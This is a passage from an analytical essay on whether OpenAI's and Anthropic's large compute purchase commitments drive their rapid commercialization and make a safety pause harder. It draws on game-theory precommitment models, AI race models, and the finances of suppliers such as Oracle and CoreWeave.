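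OpenAI has also made the advertisements harder to notice. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that they first appeared in a shaded box with a clear "sponsored" label at the top. The latest design has no box and puts the label to the side, though OpenAI says users can still tell advertisements from answers.

OpenAI says advertising helps pay for free access to ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use each week across its free and paid versions. That is partly an argument about compute, because every free answer uses some. But the argument doesn't depend on long contracts, because free users would cost OpenAI money even if it paid for machines by the hour. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* gives another motive, which is to raise revenue before a possible share listing.

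Advertising revenue is also tiny beside the compute bill. OpenAI's July 2026 plan works out at about $171 billion a year, and advertising's pace of $1 billion a year is 0.6% of that. Reports disagree about advertising revenue for 2026. AdExchanger says it is running below OpenAI's first forecast of $2.4 billion, while *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI is on course for $2.5 billion in "booked" revenue. Because advertising reached the $1 billion pace only in August, OpenAI would need a pace of about $6 billion a year for the last four months to earn $2.5 billion by December. The higher figure probably includes orders that OpenAI hasn't yet fulfilled. If OpenAI is selling advertising because of its compute bills, it must be counting on that revenue to grow enormously.

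The fixed-minimum contracts have the clearest connection to the bills. Kahn reports that Anthropic has increasingly pushed for them because it recognises the mismatch between its own long commitments and customers who can leave at any time. The bills seem to have changed how Anthropic sells, but that doesn't mean they made it sell recklessly. A customer who has promised a minimum would normally keep paying during a release delay, so these contracts could make it easier for Anthropic to afford to delay a release for safety.

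Price cuts are harder to interpret. Besides the 40% reduction in the cost of a task on Opus 5.5, Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. Under the bills and lock-in accounts, a lab with idle machines has good reason to cut prices, but Anthropic had too little compute and was paying extra for short-term capacity in the same quarter. Competition is a more likely reason, since OpenAI had cut its prices in July and released GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic may also have been preparing for the capacity due from SpaceX at the end of the year.

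Anthropic has also released models faster. It launched Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with two versions in between, so a new one came about every three months. Four more followed by late September 2026, or about one every two months. The faster pace coincides with the large contracts of April to August, but also with strong competition. thezvi writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and were impressed by Astra, which would make any lab rush to release a replacement. Anthropic's growing use of its own models in research may also have sped up development.

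### Did the conduct begin before the contracts?

Much of the argument for fast commercialization predates OpenAI's commitments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. Altman was already defending early releases in May 2024, when OpenAI still depended on Microsoft for its compute. "We ship imperfect products," he said, explaining that feedback from users helps OpenAI improve them (Hetzner, 2024). He added that people want AI to arrive gradually and to have some influence over it.

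The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 is less useful evidence because OpenAI's leaders already knew about the Oracle and CoreWeave bills. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) describes Altman's mood after the messy launch as "full speed ahead", and reports that business demand for the model had doubled within 48 hours and was reaching the limits of OpenAI's capacity. The press reported the $300 billion price of the Oracle contract a month later, but OpenAI had signed its first CoreWeave contract in March and announced the Oracle agreement in July.

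Anthropic's rapid growth began before it signed any gigawatt-scale compute contracts. Its annualised revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $8 billion and $10 billion in 2025. It signed its first contracts of that size only in the autumn of 2025, so they can't have caused the growth that came before them.

The main exception is advertising, which OpenAI adopted only after signing most of its large contracts. That timing fits the view that the commitments cause fast commercialization, but it could also be explained by OpenAI having so many free users that the potential income from them was hard to ignore. The evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders changed their minds because of what the company owed, and none of them has said so.

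The contracts themselves also need explaining. *Why OpenAI's $300 billion deal with Oracle* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $12 billion when the Oracle price became public, about a fifth of the contract's yearly cost. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who says he doesn't believe AI is a bubble, found investors' confusion understandable. OpenAI's existing bills could not have forced it to sign such a contract, so its leaders must have expected demand to grow enormously, or wanted others to think they did.

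### Do labs with larger bills sell faster?

If compute commitments cause fast commercialization, a lab should hurry more the more it owes relative to its revenue. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had announced contracts of about $610 billion against annualised revenue of $20 billion, a ratio of about 30. By the autumn of 2026, its contracts came to about $725 billion and its revenue was reportedly close to $70 billion a year, a ratio of about 10. If the commitments were driving its conduct, OpenAI would be expected to relax somewhat, but it kept adding countries to its advertising business and cut prices sharply. This is only slight evidence against the view that the commitments cause the hurry, because the latest revenue figure comes from unnamed sources and $725 billion is still a very large sum to owe.

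The ratio of Anthropic's purchase commitments to its revenue hardly changed. At the end of 2025, its minimum commitments, excluding equipment leases, were about $55 billion, or roughly six times its annualised revenue. Six months later they had risen to $265.6 billion, but annualised revenue had risen to about $46 billion, so the ratio was still about six. Adding the leases that had not yet started brings the June ratio to about 13. The $900.9 billion total that EconoTimes reported in November was also about 13 times annualised revenue, based on the latest quarter, though the two totals don't cover exactly the same contracts.

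This steady ratio of commitments to revenue suggests that Anthropic signs new contracts as its sales grow. That fits the belief account, in which leaders see more demand, raise their forecasts and order more compute. The commitments could still create pressure, because a company that always owes six times its revenue has to keep growing to keep up with its bills. But the steady ratio makes it less likely that commitments are growing faster than sales and forcing the company to sell more to catch up.

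How Anthropic uses its compute is better evidence. In the first half of 2026, customers wanted more compute than it had, and serving them was very profitable. Anthropic still spent about two-thirds of its compute budget on training, research and its own use. Some of that spending was commercial too, because it needs new models to keep its customers. But it gave up sales it could have made that year in order to build stronger models, which is hard to explain if its main concern was short-term revenue to pay its bills.

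Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic can't isolate the effect of their compute bills, because the companies differ in other ways. OpenAI has a huge number of nonpaying consumers, so advertising suits it. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which would explain why it sought long contracts instead.

### Do Google and Meta behave differently?

If compute bills drive fast commercialization, Google and Meta should be under less pressure to sell AI quickly, because they can pay for compute out of their advertising income. Yet Google seems to be moving quickly too. At the end of 2025 OpenAI, the lab with the largest bills relative to its revenue, declared an internal "code red", an emergency push to improve its products. Sources connects this with competition from Google, which had taken some of OpenAI's consumers by April 2026.

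There is a little evidence that the commitments do not cause fast commercialization. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model, about a month before thezvi wrote about Anthropic's prospectus at the end of October, and the model was still in an evaluation period when he wrote. A lab desperate for revenue might have sold it widely at once, but a single delay could also have technical or safety reasons.

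Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google also has to protect the advertising business that pays for its AI, because people who ask a chatbot may stop using a search engine. Meta, which has planned data centres on a scale close to OpenAI's, is in a similar position because AI could change how people spend time online. If these companies move as fast as the labs, the reason may be fear for their old businesses rather than a belief they share with the labs. The comparison shows that a company can race without long contracts to pay for, but not that OpenAI would do so.

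### What happened when revenue disappointed?

OpenAI missed internal revenue targets before April 2026, yet its $856 billion plan from July was well above its February target. Even if a wider definition explains part of the increase, the old contracts can't explain the rest. They can stop a lab from cutting its spending, but they can't make it plan additional purchases. Leaders who saw the shortfall as temporary would be willing to plan more, as the belief account predicts. OpenAI's revenue did recover in the third quarter.

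OpenAI also tried to sell more widely after the shortfall. The new Microsoft terms let it reach customers through any cloud company, and it then made the July price cut and began showing advertisements in more countries. The bills account predicts this, but most companies do the same after losing customers to a rival, as OpenAI had.

If the lock-in account is right, a disappointed lab will drop its optional plans but keep the contracts it can't cancel. OpenAI's decision to drop the Abilene expansion but keep the main Oracle contract seems to fit this pattern. However, slow financing talks reportedly contributed to the decision, and the July plan doesn't seem like one that leaders would make if they had lost confidence.

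Anthropic's weakest recent quarter was the third of 2026, when its growth slowed and it made an operating loss. In October and November it agreed to higher minimum payments to Google and Microsoft and took more capacity from SpaceX. Its existing contracts did not require this. However, revenue had still grown by 47% in three months and the company was short of machines, so its leaders had little reason to doubt their forecast.

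Amodei's account of the industry suggests what would happen if demand fell short of expectations. In his simplified example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half of the compute to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion, and the other half for training, so it makes $50 billion. The lab chooses the total amount of compute in advance, but the split depends on demand. If customers spend only $90 billion, serving them takes $30 billion of compute, and the lab loses $10 billion even before its other costs. It also has $70 billion of compute left for training instead of $50 billion.

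Weak sales could therefore speed up capability research, at least until the money ran out. A lab without a commitment might want less research compute. Amodei says that returns diminish, since going from $50 billion to $70 billion gets a model only 1.4 times as large, and that the lab might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on customers or engineers. But if the lab already owes the money, using the machines for research costs almost nothing more. This would be a form of lock-in, and it could happen even if no one at the lab felt pressure to sell.

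### Competition and investors

Competition is the biggest obstacle to identifying the effect of compute bills, because it encourages nearly all the same behavior. It pushes labs to order compute early, release models quickly, cut prices and look for new customers. When OpenAI and Anthropic act alike, each could be responding to the other rather than to its own bills. Competition may also affect labs' conduct through the bills, if a lab signs a large contract because a rival has just signed one.

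Pressure from investors could also cause fast commercialization. OpenAI needs to raise more money and is preparing for a listing, and either would give it a reason to show fast growth in 2026, regardless of what it owes its suppliers. The pressure at Anthropic is probably weaker. thezvi explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't force them to put growth first. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later and reduce its employees' wealth.

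Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, reports that Amodei described Anthropic as struggling to balance safety with commercial pressure. The admission is useful because it goes against the image Anthropic wants to present, but it doesn't show how much of the pressure comes from suppliers' bills and how much from rivals or investors.

### Which explanation fits best

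Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, which supports the view that the commitments drive conduct. The warning describes something Anthropic has to do now, and investors could sue if it were misleading, although the company's lawyers had good reason to list every possible risk. Anthropic has also changed its customer contracts to suit its supplier contracts. OpenAI turned to advertising after committing to buy far more compute than it could pay for, and Altman listed new products when he explained how the company would pay for it. The absence of a memo tying a model's release to a compute bill proves little, since labs would rarely give such a reason publicly and leaders may not notice its influence on them.

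The opposing case is that the compute commitments are too recent to explain the labs' fast commercialization. Altman was defending early releases in 2024, and Anthropic was growing tenfold annually before it had any very large contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept buying compute when they could have stopped, and Google has competed just as hard without needing AI revenue to pay its suppliers. Anthropic also kept most of its compute for research while paying customers waited.

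Leaders' beliefs explain more of this record than the commitments do. Their expectations about demand, reinforced by competition, are enough to explain both the contracts and most of the fast commercialization. The bills have probably had a smaller effect of their own, most clearly in Anthropic's push for minimum payments and possibly in OpenAI's move into advertising. The idea that commitments could keep a lab moving fast after its leaders have doubts is almost untested, because the leaders of both labs have stayed confident and demand has mostly justified their confidence. Of the three explanations, this one is the most worrying for a safety pause, since a lab might start to doubt that going fast is wise when it can no longer afford to slow down.

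### What would separate them

Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 partly test whether compute bills cause fast commercialization. The sales added more than $100 billion to its cash without changing its compute contracts or, presumably, its leaders' views about AI. If the bills had been pushing Anthropic to release models early, it should now be more willing to wait. A change would be hard to see, because Anthropic already had enough cash for the next year's payments and public shareholders bring pressure of their own.

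A fall in expected demand would be a much better test. Suppose that in late 2027 Anthropic and Google both lower their forecasts for AI sales by a third. Anthropic can give up its SpaceX machines on 90 days' notice, and doing so would be consistent with all three accounts. The accounts differ on how it would use the capacity from Google, Amazon and Broadcom that it has to pay for anyway. If it releases fewer models and leaves some of those machines idle, as the belief account predicts, the contracts have little effect on its conduct. If it cuts prices and rushes out new products to fill the machines while Google slows down, the payments it owes are the most likely reason, because competition and the loss of demand would affect both companies.

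Internal records could settle the question sooner. Board papers or emails might show that a leader wanted to delay a model but gave in because the lab had to pay its suppliers. Or they might show that leaders chose release dates based on what rivals were doing, without mentioning the bills. A regulator or court could obtain these records, but nobody outside the labs can tell now what they contain.

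## Large purchases as a precommitment to the race

A compute contract can also change what other labs do. A rival that sees a lab buy enough compute for years of training may give up trying to catch up or conclude that the lab will never agree to pause. This would make the purchase a precommitment, which means visibly giving up future options in order to influence what others do.

### Binding oneself to influence others

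Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows this and holds out for more. The buyer then makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with someone else that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The essay became a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

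The bet works only if the seller knows about it, the buyer can't cheaply cancel it, and it changes what the buyer would do if the seller asked for more. Schelling points out that contracts can often be canceled cheaply. For example, the seller could offer the other party to the bet a small sum to release the buyer. Bets with many people would be harder to undo, because the seller would have to negotiate with all of them.

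Both sides may also bind themselves at the same time. If a buyer and a seller each mail a binding final offer before receiving the other's, they may lose a sale that both wanted.

Schelling's book also describes "coercive deficiency", the tactic of spending a yearly budget so early that the need for more money becomes urgent. A lab that orders more compute than it can pay for puts similar pressure on its investors, whether or not it means to.

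### How capacity can keep rivals out

The economist Michael Spence applied this idea to factories in 1977. In his model, an established company builds more capacity than it needs, so that it can flood the market if a rival enters. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Avinash Dixit found the model flawed because the company wouldn't want to carry out this threat once a rival had entered.

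*The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979) studied how a company's decisions before a rival enters the market affect what the rival expects afterwards. In the version published in 1980, capacity makes a threat believable by lowering the cost of producing more. A company that has already paid for capacity pays only the running costs, while a newcomer has to pay for the capacity too.

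Suppose a product sells for $100 minus $1 for every unit on the market. Each unit costs $30 in capacity and $10 to run, and a newcomer must also spend $150 to set up.

- If neither company has bought capacity early, each sells 20 units at $60. The newcomer earns $400 before its set-up cost, so it enters.
- If the established company has already paid for 40 units of capacity, it will use all of them even if a rival enters. The newcomer could do no better than sell 10 units at $50. It would earn $100, less than its set-up cost, so it stays out.

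In the second case the established company sells 40 units at $60 and earns $800 after paying for its capacity, twice what it would have earned by sharing the market. It uses all of its capacity. But *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000) found that a company may hold idle capacity to keep a rival out if the two compete on price, and that deterrence can arise because capacity takes time to build.

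Growing demand can defeat this strategy. If customers were willing to pay $30 more per unit, the newcomer could sell 25 units at $65 and earn $625, so the same 40 units of capacity would no longer keep it out.

### Du Pont's titanium dioxide plant

In the 1970s, the US chemical company Du Pont considered this kind of strategy for titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper and plastics. Pankaj Ghemawat studied the case in 1984, and the lecture slides *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* give his figures. Du Pont had about a third of the market and was the only company with a low-cost process for making the pigment from a cheap ore. When ore prices rose and pollution rules tightened in 1970–71, Du Pont's costs rose by about 10% and its rivals' by about 20%.

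In May 1972 Du Pont decided to build enough capacity to meet all the expected growth in demand. The plan included a 200,000-ton plant at DeLisle, Mississippi, in an industry with a total capacity of 770,000 tons. By 1975 demand was weaker than expected, and loose enforcement of pollution rules had kept rivals' older plants open. Du Pont was short of cash and worried about its credit rating, so it compared a cautious strategy with two versions of its growth plan.

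| Strategy | Du Pont's market share in 1985 | Rivals' expansion, 1975–81 | Discounted cash flow, 1975–84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge existing plants only | 43% | 160,000 tons | $14 million |
| Open DeLisle in 1978 | Under 55% | 110,000 tons | $53 million |
| Open DeLisle in late 1979 | 55% | 50,000 tons | $73 million |

Du Pont went ahead with its DeLisle plant, expecting this to cut rivals' construction by up to two-thirds and, as a result, raise long-run prices by about 3%.

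Ghemawat asked whether Du Pont was trying to keep rivals from expanding or simply using its lower costs. Growth was the better choice if Du Pont required a return below 13.2% a year, or below 19.6% once the gain from higher prices was counted. If the required return fell between those figures, growth was the better choice only because of its effect on rivals. The slides treat a required return in that range as almost certain, but top-rated corporate bonds then paid only 7.3–8.8%, so the conclusion depends on Du Pont having demanded a much higher return from a risky plant.

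The figures in the table are Du Pont's forecasts, so they don't show that rivals held back. Rosenbaum found in *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing* that the company with the cost advantage in this industry could have stopped its rivals from expanding by adding capacity itself.

The leading AI labs are less able to deter rivals than Du Pont was. Du Pont had a process its rivals didn't use, and it believed the market had room for only one efficient new plant. OpenAI and Anthropic can rent similar machines, often from the same suppliers, and demand for AI has been growing much faster than demand for pigment did.

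### A game between two labs

A large purchase could also undermine a pause that both labs would prefer. Suppose labs A and B each decide whether to stop training stronger models for six months. The invented payoffs below are in millions of dollars and allow for the risk of an accident.

If both labs pause, each earns 100 from its existing models. A lab that continues alone earns 120 but pays 50 for extra compute, which leaves 70. If both continue, each earns 90 and has 40 left after paying for compute. A lab that pauses alone loses customers and earns only 20.

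| A's choice | B's choice | Payoffs if both pay by usage (A, B) | Payoffs if A has prepaid (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 100, 100 | 50, 100 |
| Continue | Pause | 70, 20 | 70, 20 |
| Pause | Continue | 20, 70 | −30, 70 |
| Continue | Continue | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

If both labs pay for compute by usage, neither gains by breaking a shared pause, because its payoff would be 70 instead of 100. But neither wants to pause alone, so a race is also stable, and each lab will do what it expects the other to do.

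Now suppose A signs a take-or-pay contract for the extra compute. It owes the 50 even if it pauses, so a shared pause is worth only 50 to A, while continuing alone is still worth 70. A will continue whatever B does. B sees this and also continues, and each lab ends up with 40.

A would be better off with a shared pause, so it has no reason to sign just to beat B. It might sign because it already expects a race. Suppose ordering early gets A a discount worth 10. If it signs, both labs race and it gets 50. If it doesn't sign, it gets 100 from a shared pause or 40 from a race. Even though signing makes a race certain, it is the better choice if A thinks the chance of a race without signing is above five in six.

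In other versions of the example, the contract changes nothing:

- If A can earn 40 by using the machines to serve customers during the pause, a shared pause is worth 90 to it, and it still prefers to pause.
- If A has prepaid only 20 of the 50, a shared pause is worth 80, which is also more than 70.
- If the danger is greater, so that continuing alone earns 90 instead of 120, A gets 40 by continuing and 50 by pausing.
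- If continuing alone earns 170, both labs would race even without the contract.

With the original payoffs, a shared pause remains stable as long as A's prepayment, minus what A can earn from the machines during the pause, is below 30.

### Do real compute contracts bind the labs in this way?

The labs and their suppliers have publicized the size of many contracts, in dollars or gigawatts, but have said much less about how a lab could leave them. OpenAI's exit terms with Oracle are still secret, and most of Anthropic's exit terms became public only in its October 2026 prospectus, after it had signed the contracts. A rival could see how much compute a lab had ordered, but not how firmly the lab was bound to pay for it.

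The contracts also differ in how hard they are to reverse. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has a 90-day exit, but Anthropic also has chip leases it can't end early. A lab and its supplier can always agree to change a contract, as the parties to Schelling's bet could, but Anthropic has at least ten suppliers and would need many negotiations to get out of all its contracts. A supplier that released a lab might also pass the machines to a rival, so one lab's pause could give its rival more compute for training.

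A training pause would free machines that could serve customers. But Anthropic warns investors that leased capacity may not suit its later needs, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that this could happen to compute built for training.

Customers wanted more compute in 2026 than Anthropic could provide, so during a training pause it could probably have earned a lot by using the compute it had bought for training to serve them. Its purchase contracts therefore gave it only a weak reason to reject a shared pause. That reason would be stronger if demand fell, or if the pause also required Anthropic to stop selling its models.

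### Did rivals back off or buy more?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have been deterred. The table shows their main public purchases and plans in order.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate plan, $500 billion | – |
| March 2025 | CoreWeave, $11.9 billion | – |
| July to September 2025 | Oracle, $300 billion; letter of intent with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts | – |
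| October 2025 | Microsoft, $250 billion | Google, more than a gigawatt of TPUs |
| November 2025 | Amazon, $38 billion | Microsoft, $30 billion; Fluidstack project, $50 billion |
| February 2026 | Amazon extension, $100 billion; spending target of about $600 billion by 2030 | – |
| April to May 2026 | – | Amazon, more than $100 billion; Google and Broadcom, 3.5 gigawatts; SpaceX, nearly $45 billion |
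| July to August 2026 | Spending plan of $856 billion for 2026–2030 | Nscale, up to $44.6 billion; Lambda, $41.3 billion |
| October to November 2026 | – | Higher minimums for Google and Microsoft; more SpaceX capacity |

OpenAI made the first very large announcements. Anthropic announced its Google deal in October 2025, about a month after the price of OpenAI's Oracle contract became public. The deal was probably not a response to that price, since a contract that large takes time to negotiate, but Anthropic had known about OpenAI's Stargate plans since January.

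In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, nearly quintupled. OpenAI lowered its spending target in February, before most of Anthropic's largest deals, and raised its plans in July, after them. The timing is consistent with each lab responding to the other's purchases, but also with the simpler explanation that both saw demand growing and ordered more.

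Suppliers made deterrence harder by selling to both labs. Amazon and Microsoft each have large contracts with the two labs and an interest in building enough capacity for both.

The purchases may have discouraged smaller companies from competing. A start-up that decided it could never afford a gigawatt of compute would probably not have announced the decision, so public records can't show how often this happened.

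OpenAI and Anthropic have both made commitments, much like Schelling's buyer and seller with their crossed letters. Both could succeed if the market grows enough, but otherwise both will have bills that make it costly to step back from the race.

### What recent race models assume about compute

Two economic models from late 2026 examine when labs could slow down together. Neither lets a lab buy compute to influence its rivals, so they don't directly test the precommitment argument. But their assumptions show where compute contracts would matter.

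*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, up to a maximum speed of 1. Safety work advances at speed g. If either firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each step of development raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

The result depends on λ, a measure of the disaster risk the firms face if they race:

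- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable, and the firms can't keep to a shared safe pace permanently.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but permanent racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, the firms could settle into either pattern, as in the two-lab game before A prepaid. A leader whose rival always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing immediately and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while first, so it races, though both firms would do better if they paced together.

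Compute doesn't appear in this model, and development has no direct cost, so the firms resemble labs that have already paid for their machines. A lab that paid by usage would gain less from each step. As a rough illustration, suppose that paying by usage lowered α from 2 to 1.6. The cutoffs would fall to 0.3 and 0.8. If λ were 0.4, only labs that paid by usage could keep to a shared safe pace. If λ were above 1, pacing would be stable either way.

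Prepaid compute could also help a shared slowdown last. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sometimes keep to a slower pace by each threatening to race if the other cheats. In practice, a lab needs compute to carry out that threat, and a lab that already has it could respond quickly.

The threat works less well if a firm can hide its progress. In the model, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival sees the new technology, so the longer the delay before release, the harder it is to sustain pacing. Announcing a compute contract doesn't solve this problem, because rivals can't tell from the contract whether a lab is using its machines for training or for customers. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a lab's internal models could help.

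The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) doesn't let labs decide how much compute to buy. Each lab's compute doubles every six months regardless of the lab's choices. A lab chooses only what share goes to capability research; 5% is reserved for safety, and the rest goes to customers. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy what all of them stand to gain.

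In the main scenario, three racing labs each put half their compute into capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule that maximizes their combined payoff, they would each put 0.06% of their compute into this research and take 69 months, and the risk would fall to about 6%. If only one lab cut its share to 0.06%, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall only to 57%.

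These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose a 50% research share. When the starting risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

If compute keeps growing as assumed, and all the labs cut their research share from 50% to 25%, they would finish only about four months later, because the machines they had ordered under long contracts would keep arriving. A shared slowdown that left existing contracts in place would therefore need much deeper cuts in research to gain significant time.

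Most of the compute taken from research would go to customers, but Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs. That revenue could help the labs pay their suppliers during a slowdown, as it does for lab A in the version of the two-lab game where the pause holds. If customers didn't want the extra capacity, the labs would have to pay for it from savings or new investment, and each would have more reason to return to the race.

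## Suppliers and lenders who depend on continued growth

Suppliers have borrowed heavily because they expect income from labs' compute purchases. Oracle, which has OpenAI's largest contract, owed $129.5 billion at the end of May 2026. Suppliers and their lenders would lose money if a lab paused and then couldn't pay, or ordered less in future, so they have a reason to want the labs to keep growing.

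### How a contract becomes debt

A supplier that signs a large compute contract usually doesn't have the machines yet. It adds the contract to its backlog, which helps persuade lenders that it can repay them. It then builds or leases a data centre and fills it with chips. The lab normally starts paying when the machines are running, so the supplier may carry the debt for a year or more before the income arrives.

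Oracle borrows mainly on its own credit, so its lenders rely on the whole company's earnings. CoreWeave often borrows against a particular contract, using the chips as security and the customer's payments to repay the loan. The German stock-market article *CoreWeave Aktie* describes one such loan, for $4.3 billion, secured on chips that CoreWeave runs for Meta. Investors offered to lend more than $10 billion, so lenders still wanted such deals in December 2026.

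Suppose a supplier signs a five-year take-or-pay contract worth $100 million a year. The supplier repays $65 million a year on the loan for the machines and spends $20 million on rent and power, which leaves $15 million a year.

| What the lab does | What the supplier receives that year | Result for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the machines off but keeps paying | $100 million | $15 million left over, or a little more because it uses less power |
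| Pays three months late | $75 million | $10 million short until the money arrives |
| Negotiates a 30% cut | $70 million | $15 million short, unless someone else rents the spare machines |
| Stops paying | Nothing | $85 million short, unless it finds a new customer |

A safety pause doesn't harm this supplier as long as the lab pays. Even if the lab stops paying, the supplier can cover its costs by renting the machines to someone else for $85 million a year, 15% less than the original price. Finding a renter at that price would be easy when compute is as scarce as it was in 2026, but much harder if several labs stopped buying at once and rental prices fell.

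### Oracle

Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion at the end of August 2026. If that total still includes all of OpenAI's $300 billion contract, the contract makes up about 45% of the backlog.

Oracle had a backlog of $638 billion at the end of May, according to its *Annual Report* (2026). It expected to earn about 12% of that in the next year and 68% in the four years after that, or about $77 billion in the first year and an average of $108 billion in each of the next four. Its total revenue in the year to May was $67.4 billion.

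Oracle has to build the data centres first. In the year to May, its operations brought in $32.0 billion of cash and it spent $55.7 billion on data centres and other equipment, so its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. Its debt rose by about $37 billion that year, and it issued bonds maturing as late as 2066. In the next quarter, its free cash flow was minus $5 billion, and it raised $20 billion by selling shares.

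Oracle raised another $20 billion in November, half from shares and half from bonds. The new bonds pay between 7% and 8.5% interest, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*. Oracle's fixed-rate bonds issued in the year to May pay between 4.45% and 6.85%. Part of the increase probably reflects higher interest rates in general, since markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December.

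When Oracle said on 20 November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded, it meant that it had arranged the money to build what it had promised, not that OpenAI could pay. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reproduces the full statement, in which Oracle counts financing from its vendors and forecasts more than $30 billion of free cash flow in the year to May 2029. By then, OpenAI is due to pay Oracle about $60 billion a year. If it paid only half, the shortfall would be about as large as the forecast free cash flow, before any savings on power and other costs.

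Oracle warns in its annual report that if an important customer couldn't pay, it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space" and left with the related equipment and debt. Its leases typically don't match its customer contracts in length or price, and it might not find another tenant on acceptable terms. A lower credit rating could then raise its interest costs, force it to put up more collateral and disqualify it from some contracts.

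Companies list every risk they can think of in these reports. Oracle also has some protection, because it can postpone building work it hasn't committed to and earns about $24.5 billion a year from software. No customer provided as much as 10% of its revenue in the year to May, because OpenAI's main contract doesn't begin until 2027. Oracle has therefore borrowed to serve OpenAI before receiving any of its largest payments.

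Analysts disagree about how dangerous this is. One told SiliconANGLE that Oracle had "too many eggs in the OpenAI basket". Holger Mueller of Constellation Research replied that Oracle is growing so fast that it has to build the data centres regardless. Investors seem to share some of the worry. ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026) notes that Oracle's shares closed at $101.17 on the day of the statement, about 13% below the $116 that investors had paid for new shares earlier that month.

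### CoreWeave

CoreWeave depends less on OpenAI than Oracle does, but it would have much more trouble absorbing the loss if a customer failed. Its revenue and spending figures come from IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds*, and its backlog and interest costs from *CoreWeave Aktie*.

| | Oracle | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | $664 billion (August 2026) | $132.5 billion (September 2026) |
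| OpenAI's share of the backlog | Up to about 45% | Up to about 17% |
| Revenue forecast | At least $90 billion (year to May 2027) | $13.0–13.3 billion (2026) |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 7% (year to May 2026) | 23% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Capital spending compared with revenue | 83% (year to May 2026) | Nearly three times (2026 forecast) |

If OpenAI pays CoreWeave the full $22.4 billion evenly over about five years, it will pay roughly $4.5 billion a year, about a third of CoreWeave's 2026 revenue. CoreWeave's interest costs are about $3.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and it has no large software business that could cover a shortfall.

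CoreWeave also depends on Nvidia, which sells it chips, owns about 12% of it and invested $2 billion in it in January 2026. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, CoreWeave's shares fell by about 6% in morning trading, as investors wondered whether Nvidia would keep supporting companies like CoreWeave at the same pace.

### How investors reacted to talk of a slowdown

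Supplier shares fell several times in the second half of 2026, but only one of the falls in the table followed a call for slower AI development.

| Date | News | Share price reaction |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Oracle plans to borrow more | Oracle falls 9% in late trading |
| September 2026 | Amodei and Altman call for a more measured pace of frontier development | Data-centre companies and specialist AI clouds fall sharply |
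| October 2026 | Investors worry about debt and demand for AI | CoreWeave falls 25% in a week |
| December 2026 | OpenAI reportedly misses its revenue target | CoreWeave falls about 7%; Oracle falls too |

The September fall is the best evidence that investors in the suppliers dislike the idea of a safety slowdown. Insider Monkey's *Bernstein Flags CoreWeave as Most Exposed to an AI Training Slowdown* reports that the two chief executives' comments contributed to the fall, and that the research firm Bernstein considered CoreWeave the company most exposed to a slowdown.

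The reaction is a little surprising, because a training pause wouldn't reduce what customers owe under CoreWeave's take-or-pay contracts. Investors were probably thinking about future contracts. CoreWeave plans to spend nearly three times its revenue on new equipment this year, so it needs new loans to buy the equipment and new customer orders to use it. A lab could keep paying its bills throughout a pause and still harm its suppliers by ordering less afterwards.

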